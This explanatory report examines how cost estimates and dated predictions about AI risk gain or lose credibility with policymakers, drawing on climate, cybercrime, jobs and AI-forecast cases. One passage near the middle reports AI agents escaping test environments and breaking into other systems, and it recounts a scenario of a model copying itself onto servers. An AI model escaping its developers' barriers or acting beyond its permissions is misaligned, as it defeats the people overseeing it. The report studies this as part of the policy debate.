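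A single warning can combine the second and third versions and recommend a law. In Bolton and Katok's game, students who saw both a recommendation and a probability did nearly as well as the best group on each kind of decision. The combined warning would be longer and duller than the first version, and if AI forecasts follow the pattern of the climate forecasts, fewer people would see it. An advocate who wants a headline this week therefore has a reason to claim certainty, even though doing so may ruin their reputation in 2032.

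## How do estimates of continuing losses lose credibility?

Anyone can check a yearly loss figure as soon as it is published, so an advocate who quotes one can be proved wrong without waiting until 2032. The figure's precision impresses legislators but also gives critics something to attack. Even a sound figure can lose influence if a new government stops using it, an opponent cites a larger benefit, or people get used to it.

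### A $38 trillion estimate

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They estimated that climate change would leave average incomes 19% lower in 2049 than they would be without it, a loss of $38 trillion a year. Like Jim O'Neill's estimate of 10 million deaths, this was an annual figure for a future year. A network of central banks and financial supervisors then based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

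Two critiques followed in August 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). The first pointed out that the paper also projected a 62% fall in world output by 2100, about three times similar earlier estimates. Much of the excess came from faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. Without that country's data, the results were close to those of other researchers.

In the second critique, the researcher Christof Schötz argued that the paper had not properly allowed for the way regional economies often rise and fall together. Ten regions in the same recession are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. He reported that the paper's results were no longer statistically significant once he corrected for this.

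*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 with the authors' agreement. According to the retraction note, reproduced in Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*, the necessary changes were "too substantial for a correction". The authors' revised analysis lowers the loss from 19% to 17% and widens the range of uncertainty. So by their own account, they had overstated their confidence more than the loss. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions.

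### How $4.6 billion became $1 trillion

In January 2009 the security company McAfee announced that data theft and cybercrime had cost companies worldwide more than $1 trillion the year before. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) of ProPublica traced the number to a survey of about 1,000 executives, whose companies had lost an average of $4.6 million in intellectual property, or $4.6 billion in all. A group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. A total of $1 trillion would require roughly 200,000 companies with the same average loss.

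The number appeared in McAfee's press release but not in the report it announced. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, a key contributor to the report, was "really kind of appalled" by the number. President Obama used it in his first major speech on cybersecurity, and the footnote in the White House's policy review cited the press release. Melissa Hathaway, who led that review, stopped using the number after she looked into where it came from.

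*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why surveys of losses are especially prone to this kind of error. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000 and nobody else reports a loss. The average loss is $50, which comes to $10 billion across 200 million adults. If that person made the loss up, no other answer can cancel the error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two of about 5,000 answers because together they would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total and tripled it.

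McAfee later paid the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, for a better estimate. In 2013 CSIS put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $400 billion (The Washington Times, 2013). In the CSIS press release (2013), a McAfee executive said of the earlier estimates, which included McAfee's own, that "no one has put any rigor behind the effort".

By 2020, the estimated cost of cybercrime was again about $1 trillion. McAfee's *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* reached that total by adding $945 billion in losses to $145 billion in security spending. Cybercrime had probably grown, but because the total includes security spending, a country that responds to it by buying more protection will raise the next estimate unless its losses fall by at least as much.

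### One ton of carbon, five prices

An estimate can also change without anyone finding a mistake in it. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies used it to work out how much a rule that cuts emissions is worth. Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) and an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, give these values for a ton emitted in 2030:

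| Administration | Value per ton | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $50 (2007 dollars) | Worldwide | 2.5% |
| Trump, first term | $8 (2018 dollars) | United States only | 3% |
| Biden, 2021 | $89 (2020 dollars) | Worldwide | 2.5% |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 to $380 (2020 dollars) | Worldwide | 2.5% to 1.5% |
| Trump, second term | None | | |

Inflation and better climate models explain some of the differences between the estimates, but two choices explain much of the rest. One is whether to count damage abroad. At the same 3% discount rate, leaving out that damage cut the estimated cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 from $50 to $7.

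The other choice is the discount rate, which sets how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future. A loss of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and just over $1 at 7%. Economists can advise on the rate, but how much a government should care about people in 2126 is partly a moral question, and a newly elected government can answer it differently.

The second Trump administration dropped the social cost of carbon. In May 2025 the White House official Jeffrey Clark told agencies that occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none". Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) justifies this with eight uncertainties. Some are real difficulties, such as the discount rate and future economic growth. Another is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, though very few climate scientists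 doubt that they are.

The Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon* makes a better case for the same policy, arguing that officials can get whatever value they want by choosing their assumptions. The table partly supports that argument, which applies to both parties. But without an estimate, a rule's benefit is easy to treat as zero, while its cost to industry still has a dollar figure.

### Cleaner air without a price

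The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since done something similar with a harm that scientists understand much better. Fine particles and ozone cause asthma and early deaths, and for decades the EPA estimated the dollar value of preventing these harms. In January 2026 it left that estimate out of its analysis of a rule for gas-burning turbines. A 2024 analysis had put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the new approach covers every proposal from the agency's air office.

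The EPA argued that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not monetizing a health effect is different from not considering it, and the agency has promised to resume monetizing once its models are good enough. False precision is a fair complaint about many estimates, but it is usually fixed by widening the range, and the top of the 2024 range was already more than three times the bottom. At either end of that range, the benefits would have exceeded the cost of a rule that cost $20 million a year, but with the benefits left out, the same rule would show a $20 million annual loss.

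Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the agency still counts the costs to industry. The EPA said that the health effects had become more uncertain because pollution had fallen so much. If that reasoning holds, a policy that succeeds in reducing pollution weakens the case for measuring its benefits.

AI loss figures could disappear in the same way. The FBI has published its separate count of AI-related complaints only once, and a future director could drop it. Congress could make the count harder to drop by requiring it by law.

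### What the AI fraud and incident figures measure

The FBI's $893 million is the sum of losses reported in actual complaints, not one person's reported loss multiplied by 200 million. It still depends on victims' own accounts. The average is about $40,000 per complaint, and in earlier FBI data the average loss was nearly ten times the typical loss, so a few very large cases may account for much of the total.

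The Consumer Federation of America's estimates for AI fraud ($6.3 billion) and for all online crime ($148 billion) are both about seven times the FBI's totals. The federation therefore seems to have assumed that victims report about a seventh of their losses, whether or not the criminal used AI. The total for AI fraud would be about $2.7 billion if its victims report a third of their losses, and $8.9 billion if they report a tenth.

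Neither figure separates fraud that AI caused from fraud that merely involved it, a distinction researchers now make for deaths from drug-resistant infections. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice might have succeeded with an ordinary phone call. But the FBI's count also misses cases, because victims can't always tell that an email or a voice came from AI.

Counts of AI incidents are weaker evidence. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, using a public database that relies heavily on news reports. The increase could reflect more harm or more press coverage of it. A wrongful arrest and an embarrassing chatbot reply each count as one incident, so the total can't be converted into an estimate of losses.

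### How many jobs has AI cost?

The largest current figure is for jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The figure comes from a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. According to the study, the gap is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. Its researchers name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

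The estimated number of missing jobs depends on which years the researcher treats as normal. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, extends the 2015–2019 trend and gets 3 million, twice the first estimate. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives 2.3 million, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019. The three estimates may not cover exactly the same industries, but the choice of trend alone can make a large difference. If Levanon's trend grew by 1.4% a year instead of 1.9%, the estimate would fall from 3 million to about 1.9 million.

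An advocate then has to decide how much of the gap to blame on AI. The shares below are illustrative, not estimates:

| Years that set the trend | Missing jobs | If AI caused 10% | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 750,000 |
| 2010–2019 | 2.3 million | 230,000 | 1.15 million |
| 2015–2019 | 3 million | 300,000 | 1.5 million |

The smallest and largest results differ by a factor of ten, and every one of them starts from a published gap.

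Levanon thinks AI's share is substantial because a correction after too much hiring should fade, but the gap is widening. The gap has also reached about 8% in each of three quite different groups of industries, while their output keeps growing. But employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the decline began before any company could have reorganized its work around it. AI could still explain why the decline continued.

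Comparing industries is more informative than extending a trend. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed across the wider economy. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, finds some evidence that AI has reduced demand for young white-collar workers, though AI's effect on total employment remains unclear. Industries that use a lot of AI may also differ in other ways, and to rule those out, researchers would need to follow hiring at individual companies before and after they adopt AI. Federal data don't yet allow this, because surveys often ask companies only whether they use AI, and nobody has linked the answers to what happened to their workers (Beech, 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*).

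The study supports a less striking claim than "AI has destroyed 1.5 million jobs". It shows that offices employ 1.5 million fewer people than expected, and that AI is one possible cause. An advocate who gives a committee the stronger version could therefore be embarrassed by a single informed question.

### A cost that people can live with

A correct estimate can still fail to persuade officials. According to the invitation to the presentation of *Estimating the Cost of Cyber Crime and Cyber Espionage* (Baker and Lewis, 2013), some people called the losses the greatest transfer of wealth in history, while others called them a rounding error. The paper's highest estimate for the United States, $120 billion a year, was under 1% of the economy and close to the cost of car crashes. Officials respond better to a number they can compare with something, but comparing it with car crashes reminds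 them of a loss the country already tolerates.

Last year's reported AI fraud comes to about $2.60 per American, which is the figure an opponent will use. An advocate will prefer the average of $40,000 per complaint, which comes from the same report.

People may also pay less attention to a figure when it is repeated, as they get used to familiar risks. The cybercrime series doesn't show whether this happens, because each total was higher than the last: $445 billion in 2014, close to $600 billion in 2018 and $945 billion in 2020. An AI loss that stayed the same for five years would be harder to keep in the news.

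Opponents can also point to the jobs AI creates. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) credits AI with 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineers, and more than 600,000 jobs in data centers. That is more than the 150,000 or even 750,000 jobs lost. But any of those engineers who work in American offices are already among the 31.9 million, so subtracting their jobs from the shortfall would count them twice.

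A favorable total also doesn't show who is harmed. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. A legislator who accepts that AI is good for employment overall may still vote to help the workers who would need more retraining.

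### Does a wrong figure do less harm than a failed prophecy?

When a cost estimate proves wrong, the corrected loss is usually still large. Cybercrime was still expensive after CSIS cut its total by more than half, and 17% of the world's income is still an enormous loss. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) could therefore say that the study's broad conclusions held and that climate damage outweighs the cost of ambitious action. Someone who predicted that civilization would collapse by 2020 can't reduce the claim to a smaller loss in the same way.

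Criticism of its trillion-dollar estimate seems to have done McAfee little harm. International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated* asked whether the company had inflated the number to sell software, but McAfee kept its partnership with CSIS and got another trillion-dollar headline seven years later. Politicians kept quoting the old figure long after experts had attacked it. Sponsors of a major cybersecurity bill used it in 2012, but the Senate blocked the bill that August.

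The Potsdam paper was received more harshly. Roger Pielke, a longtime critic of such research, called its retraction "long overdue" in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025). *Apocalypse Not*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, treated the paper as a failed prediction of doom. The paper gave an economic estimate, but a loss of $38 trillion a year by 2049 is large and distant enough to sound like a prophecy. Forecasts of mass unemployment from AI could meet the same response.

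Some direct evidence shows how retractions affect reputations, but it comes from scientists judging one another. In 2013, Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found that citations to an author's earlier papers fell by about 7% a year after a retraction, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. In 2015, Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg found that researchers whose results failed to replicate damaged their reputations less if they admitted the mistake. Neither study compared a wrong estimate with a failed prediction, and legislators may be less forgiving than scientists or may never hear about the correction.

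The Potsdam case falls between the two situations that Lu and colleagues compared. Outsiders found the errors, but the authors posted a revised analysis the same month and took full responsibility. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article thought that science had corrected itself as it should, while another insisted that the authors had been caught lying. A prompt correction probably protects an advocate's credibility with readers like the first, but it is unlikely to help with readers like the second, who distrusted the research before anyone found the mistake.

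## How have failed and fulfilled predictions changed the AI debate?

Since at least 2019, critics have accused people who warn about AI of raising false alarms. Few of the best-known warnings have failed, because most gave no date or one that hasn't arrived, but opponents have treated them as failures anyway.

### Four warnings and what became of them

OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and declined to release the full version. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for six months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with one ending in which it destroys humanity. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company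 Anthropic, warned of mass unemployment.

| Warning | Original wording | Probability given | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" | None | Little known misuse of GPT-2, but criminals use its successors |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | None | No dated claim to check |
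| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI systems end up "eclipsing all humans at all tasks" during 2027 | 2027 was the likeliest single year, but later was likelier overall | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" (Axios' paraphrase) | None | Not yet due; unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 |

In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It held the model back, but said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today." The more dramatic phrase "too dangerous to release" came from media coverage, according to The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. The digital rights group EFF criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

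OpenAI published the full model nine months later and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not seen anyone do it. The company correctly expected misuse to become more likely as such systems wrote more reliably. Impersonation and phishing are now common kinds of AI fraud. OpenAI had named the right harms, but GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of them. The episode did no obvious damage to the company's standing in Washington. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that the company testified in Congress about synthetic text while it was still releasing the model in stages.

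The pause letter has 31,810 signatures. Its four questions cover propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and loss of control, so it used both the chronic and catastrophic frames. The labs went on to train more powerful systems and civilization survived, but the letter had not predicted a collapse. It did call for an *immediate* pause, which a reader could fairly take to mean the danger was close.

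Amodei, who had also helped write the GPT-2 announcement, made a more checkable prediction that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. The rate was still 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). About 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach even 10%. The Burning Glass Institute's estimated gap of 1.5 million white-collar jobs would add less than one percentage point, even if AI had caused all of it and everyone affected were looking for work.

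One rebuttal came from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, whose head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model Claude than among other workers. But McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, which is where Amodei had said the harm would start.

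Amodei's emphasis has varied. In May 2026 he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, people may do far more of the remaining 10%. In June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". His original forecast could still come true, but for someone who took "one to five years" to mean about three, it looks much less likely than it did.

### How a revised date turned into a failed prophecy

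*AI 2027* used the year in its title to mean the mode, the single most likely year for AI to reach the milestone. Its median, the date by which it gave AI an even chance of doing so, was later. Many readers took 2027 as the prediction.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that 2027 will end without human-level AI, so that outcome would do little to discredit the forecast.

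In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The next month his group, the AI Futures Project, published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc. said he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the 2027 prediction now seemed "too optimistic", but quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that 2027 had never been a certainty.

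AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several outlets had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with the new median. It also acknowledged that the group hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The group added a note about the median to the front of *AI 2027* only in November 2025, seven months after publication. Its earlier hedges were in places where a journalist or a legislator's aide was unlikely to look.

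The group's record of its own forecasts gives a different impression from the headlines. These are the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave an even chance of AI as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
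| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 row is based on AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both dates about a year and a half earlier. Someone who started paying attention in April 2025 would have seen the predicted date pushed back two or three years in nine months, much as a doomsday cult postpones the end of the world. Someone who started in 2021 would have seen Lifland's date move about 27 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's ended up roughly where it began. Newspapers covered the delay, which is the part most people will have heard about.

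### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August 2025, without waiting for 2027, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his reasons. He argued that five American companies were competing closely, so no single company had all the power, and that cheap open models offered most of the capability of the best ones. He also said that AI systems were "still at zero" in setting their own goals and that people had to prompt them and check their work, though he allowed that "this could change".

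Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, adds that Sacks called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence). According to Sacks, the doomers had assumed that one model would suddenly improve itself and leave every rival behind.

Some of the predictions had failed. His evidence is reasonable against the older idea of a single project leaping ahead of the world overnight. It is very weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which was four months old and placed its takeoff two years in the future. In that scenario, competitors were only three to nine months behind the leading company, and several public models, one of them open, caught up with the leader's earlier system by early 2026, so its readers should have expected a close race in August 2025.

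The argument in Sacks's post is unlikely to have had a large effect on policy, because the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which favored deregulation, more than two weeks earlier. An executive order in December 2025 weakened state AI laws on the grounds that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". This approach also has explanations that do not depend on a forecast having failed. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, connects it with the administration's free-market views and reports that its advocates usually justify it by citing competition with China.

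By January 2026, Sacks was making a different complaint. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that 1,200 state AI laws could make America lose the race. That argument is about the harm done by the fear, and it would apply even if the warnings were accurate. The warnings' supposed failure helped the administration defend a policy it had already chosen. Sacks may have brought the same low opinion of the warnings to earlier policy discussions, so it could have had some influence before he published it.

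### Gary Marcus and the own goal

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants more work on AI safety, also criticized the people who said AGI was imminent. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that they helped bring about the situation they feared. He says their warnings that AI would soon transform the world gave free publicity to the companies building it, which grew rich on a promise they had not kept. He adds that governments heard the same warnings and decided they had to have the technology.

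Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control, and Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that years of hype had made Hegseth more aggressive. He also argues that "unrealistic melodrama" drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography, and that people may have stopped listening by the time real AGI arrives.

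Marcus does not discuss regulation, but his argument has fairly clear consequences for it. If he is right, the catastrophe frame strengthened the companies that a law would have to restrain, and it gave governments a reason to race. This failure differs from crying wolf, in which people stop believing the warnings, because Hegseth's eagerness makes sense only if he believed that AI was enormously powerful. Both failures can happen, to different people or at different times, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

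The weak point in this argument is the claim that doomers' predictions caused investors and governments to pursue AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also predicted AGI within about five years, and they had much larger audiences than any independent doomer. Investors could also look at sales, and a defense secretary might want the best available software without having read anything about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction did not distract individual readers from present harms, though the effect on a government's agenda may be different.

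Marcus's technical case has aged badly. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he wrote that forecasts of AGI in two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He saw no sign that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". By early February 2026, AI Futures Project reports, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. That doesn't show that AGI will come by 2028, but it suggests that customers find the agent much more useful than autocomplete.

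### Which false alarms, exactly?

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. But predictions that these releases have refuted are hard to find. The 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war gave no date. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

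A rule can guard against a possible danger without asserting that the danger is certain, but people often count calls for regulation as predictions. In 2023, for example, a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. It set the threshold so low that companies had already released models above it, and those models did no great harm. The threshold was a mistake, and it probably added to the impression of false alarms.

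This defense has drawbacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the most pessimistic of the well-known doomers, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster. Nobody can catch him in a failed prediction, but he also can't build up a record of successful ones. Audiences may also lose patience after hearing "soon" for ten years, even if no speaker named a year.

Where forecasters did give probabilities, they often disagreed, and the most alarming date was not representative. Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance at about 6% but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. If powerful AI has not arrived by early 2027, part of the safety community will have been right to doubt the forecast, but opponents are still likely to quote Anthropic.

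Some early forecasts did very well. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that AI systems would reason in written steps, training runs would cost $100 million and America would restrict chip exports to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists his misses. He expected the export controls in 2024, but they came in late 2022, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted. AI-generated propaganda did not increase as he had expected. This is a friendly review, because the blog's owner, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but anyone can compare the 2021 post with what happened.

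Nearly all of these successes concern what AI can do. The one clear miss on the list, propaganda, was the forecast about harm. A forecaster's good record on capabilities, such as correctly predicting that AI would write software by 2026, is a reason to take their next capability forecast seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their views on extinction.

### What 2026 changed

At the start of 2026, confidence that AGI would arrive soon was at a low point. According to Wiblin (2026), short forecasts for AGI had become popular across the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. In the second half of that year, people's forecasts became even longer than they had been before.

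Then progress sped up. AI Futures Project follows a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of coding task that an AI system can complete, based on how long the task would take a human. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but in April 2026 he changed his estimate to four months. That raises the implied growth from about 4.5 times a year to eight times.

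By mid-2026, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group rates the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, China's government merges the country's AI research into one national effort, and there was no sign of that. The group says its biggest error was about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure hadn't risen. The group graded its own predictions on measures it picked, and an outside examiner might be stricter.

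Some of the evidence is rough, including estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In two surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's staff put the speedup first at 1.25 times and then at four times. Kokotajlo thinks they overestimate it and puts it at about two times. A METR study found a speedup of at most 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

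During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems, according to a December Reuters report. For years, skeptics had been able to say that such things happened only in films. *AI 2027* had placed a related discovery in January 2027, when its fictional company finds that its newest model could probably hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped. The mid-2026 update says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is yet secure against current AI agents.

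The incidents support the warning that capable agents may get past their developers' barriers and do things nobody asked for. They are much weaker support for the claim that AI will take over, because a takeover would also require a system to stay free, gather resources and defeat people trying to stop it. Still, an advocate can now cite an event instead of a forecast, as Engagious did in its August focus groups.

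Paul Christiano, a prominent optimist who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, also changed his mind. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and leading AI scientists backed him, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

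Unlike most earlier warnings, Christiano's new one has an end date, November 2029, but it doesn't give a probability. If by "high" he means 50%, three uneventful years should halve a listener's odds that he was right rather than someone who saw no danger. If he means 20%, they should cut those odds by only a fifth. He could avoid trouble in 2029 by saying now which he means.

### Who stopped believing?

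No one has measured trust in AI forecasters before and after a prediction seemed to fail, so any judgment about lost trust has to be based on what people did. The White House probably had little trust in them to begin with. Sacks treated an uneventful 2025 as confirmation of what he already thought.

People who follow AI closely lost confidence most visibly, and many regained it within a year, as their views changed with the technology's progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, lengthened their forecasts when progress seemed slow and shortened them when coding agents improved, as forecasters should.

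British parliamentarians kept signing ControlAI's statement on extinction in the months just after newspapers reported that the predicted AI catastrophe was behind schedule. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, dated September 2025, has gathered about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Signatures don't measure trust, and the later appeal may have had better publicity. But support would probably not have grown this way if the supposedly failed predictions had badly hurt the cause.

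Doubts about a forecaster's motives may be harder to remove than doubts about accuracy. When Amodei warned about AI's effect on jobs, he told Axios that critics reply, "We don't believe you. You're just hyping it up." They distrust his motive more than his accuracy because he sells the product he warns about. A fulfilled prediction does little to reassure them, since a company that correctly says its technology is powerful still profits from saying so. Christiano, who was moving from Anthropic to a safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit, will face the same suspicion.

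The hardest tests of accuracy are still to come. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* ends about nine months later. If both dates pass without the predicted breakthrough, opponents will be able to quote them and are unlikely to mention the median forecast.

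## Does policy support won by either frame last?

New York's legislature passed a bill against catastrophic AI risk on June 12, 2025. The governor signed it 190 days later, after negotiating changes, and it takes effect in January 2027. An argument that wins over a legislator has to remain persuasive for months while opponents reply. It may have to remain persuasive for years after that, because a later legislature can postpone or repeal a law.

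### How quickly does a message wear off?

Experiments cover much shorter periods. In *Getting real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese showed framed news to 625 people and measured opinions after a day, a week and two weeks. The effect was "surprisingly persistent", though it faded much faster among people who knew a lot or very little about politics than among people with moderate knowledge. Legislators know a lot about politics but often little about AI, so it is hard to say which group they resemble.

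Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) followed members of the public and a sample of policy professionals for a month. Reading a newspaper opinion piece moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale. About half of that effect was gone after ten days, but the rest was still detectable at the end of the month. The professionals' views moved slightly less than the public's. If the same decay applied to Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs, its 6.7-point gain in demand for political action would shrink to about three points.

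Repetition did not systematically strengthen a frame's effect in a later experiment by Lecheler and de Vreese with 1,324 participants, *What a difference a day makes?* (2013), although it could when the second exposure came soon after the first. In *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, Lecheler, Keer and colleagues showed some of their 296 participants the same frame four times in two weeks and followed them for six weeks. Repetition increased the effect of a negative article but not a positive one, according to a summary in Communication Currents. This is mildly encouraging for both AI frames, since both are negative.

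Opponents' messages threaten policy support more than forgetting does. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that two equally strong opposing frames tend to cancel out when people hear them together. When they separated the messages by days or weeks in a 2010 study, most people gave more weight to the later one because the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message kept their opinions. Lecheler (2010), in *Framing politics*, also found that the latest frame had more influence, though in one of two scenarios only when more than a week had passed.

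*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of such studies, concluded that most effects outlast the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also encounter a competing frame. It found little evidence on how long framing affects behavior or emotions.

An advocate who briefs a legislator in March may therefore lose to a lobbyist who visits in May, unless a new loss figure, incident or test result gives the advocate a reason to brief the legislator again. Nobody has compared how fast the support won by each frame fades.

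Framing may also matter less as AI becomes a bigger political issue. Lecheler found large framing effects on a trade issue that seemed unimportant and none on an important welfare issue. Most experiments on AI messages took place before the 2026 election campaign, so framing may sway voters less now than it did in those experiments.

### What happens after the alarm?

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle." A problem exists for some time before most people notice it. Then a dramatic event alarms them, and they feel confident that society can solve it. Gradually they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls, another issue takes its place, and the old problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

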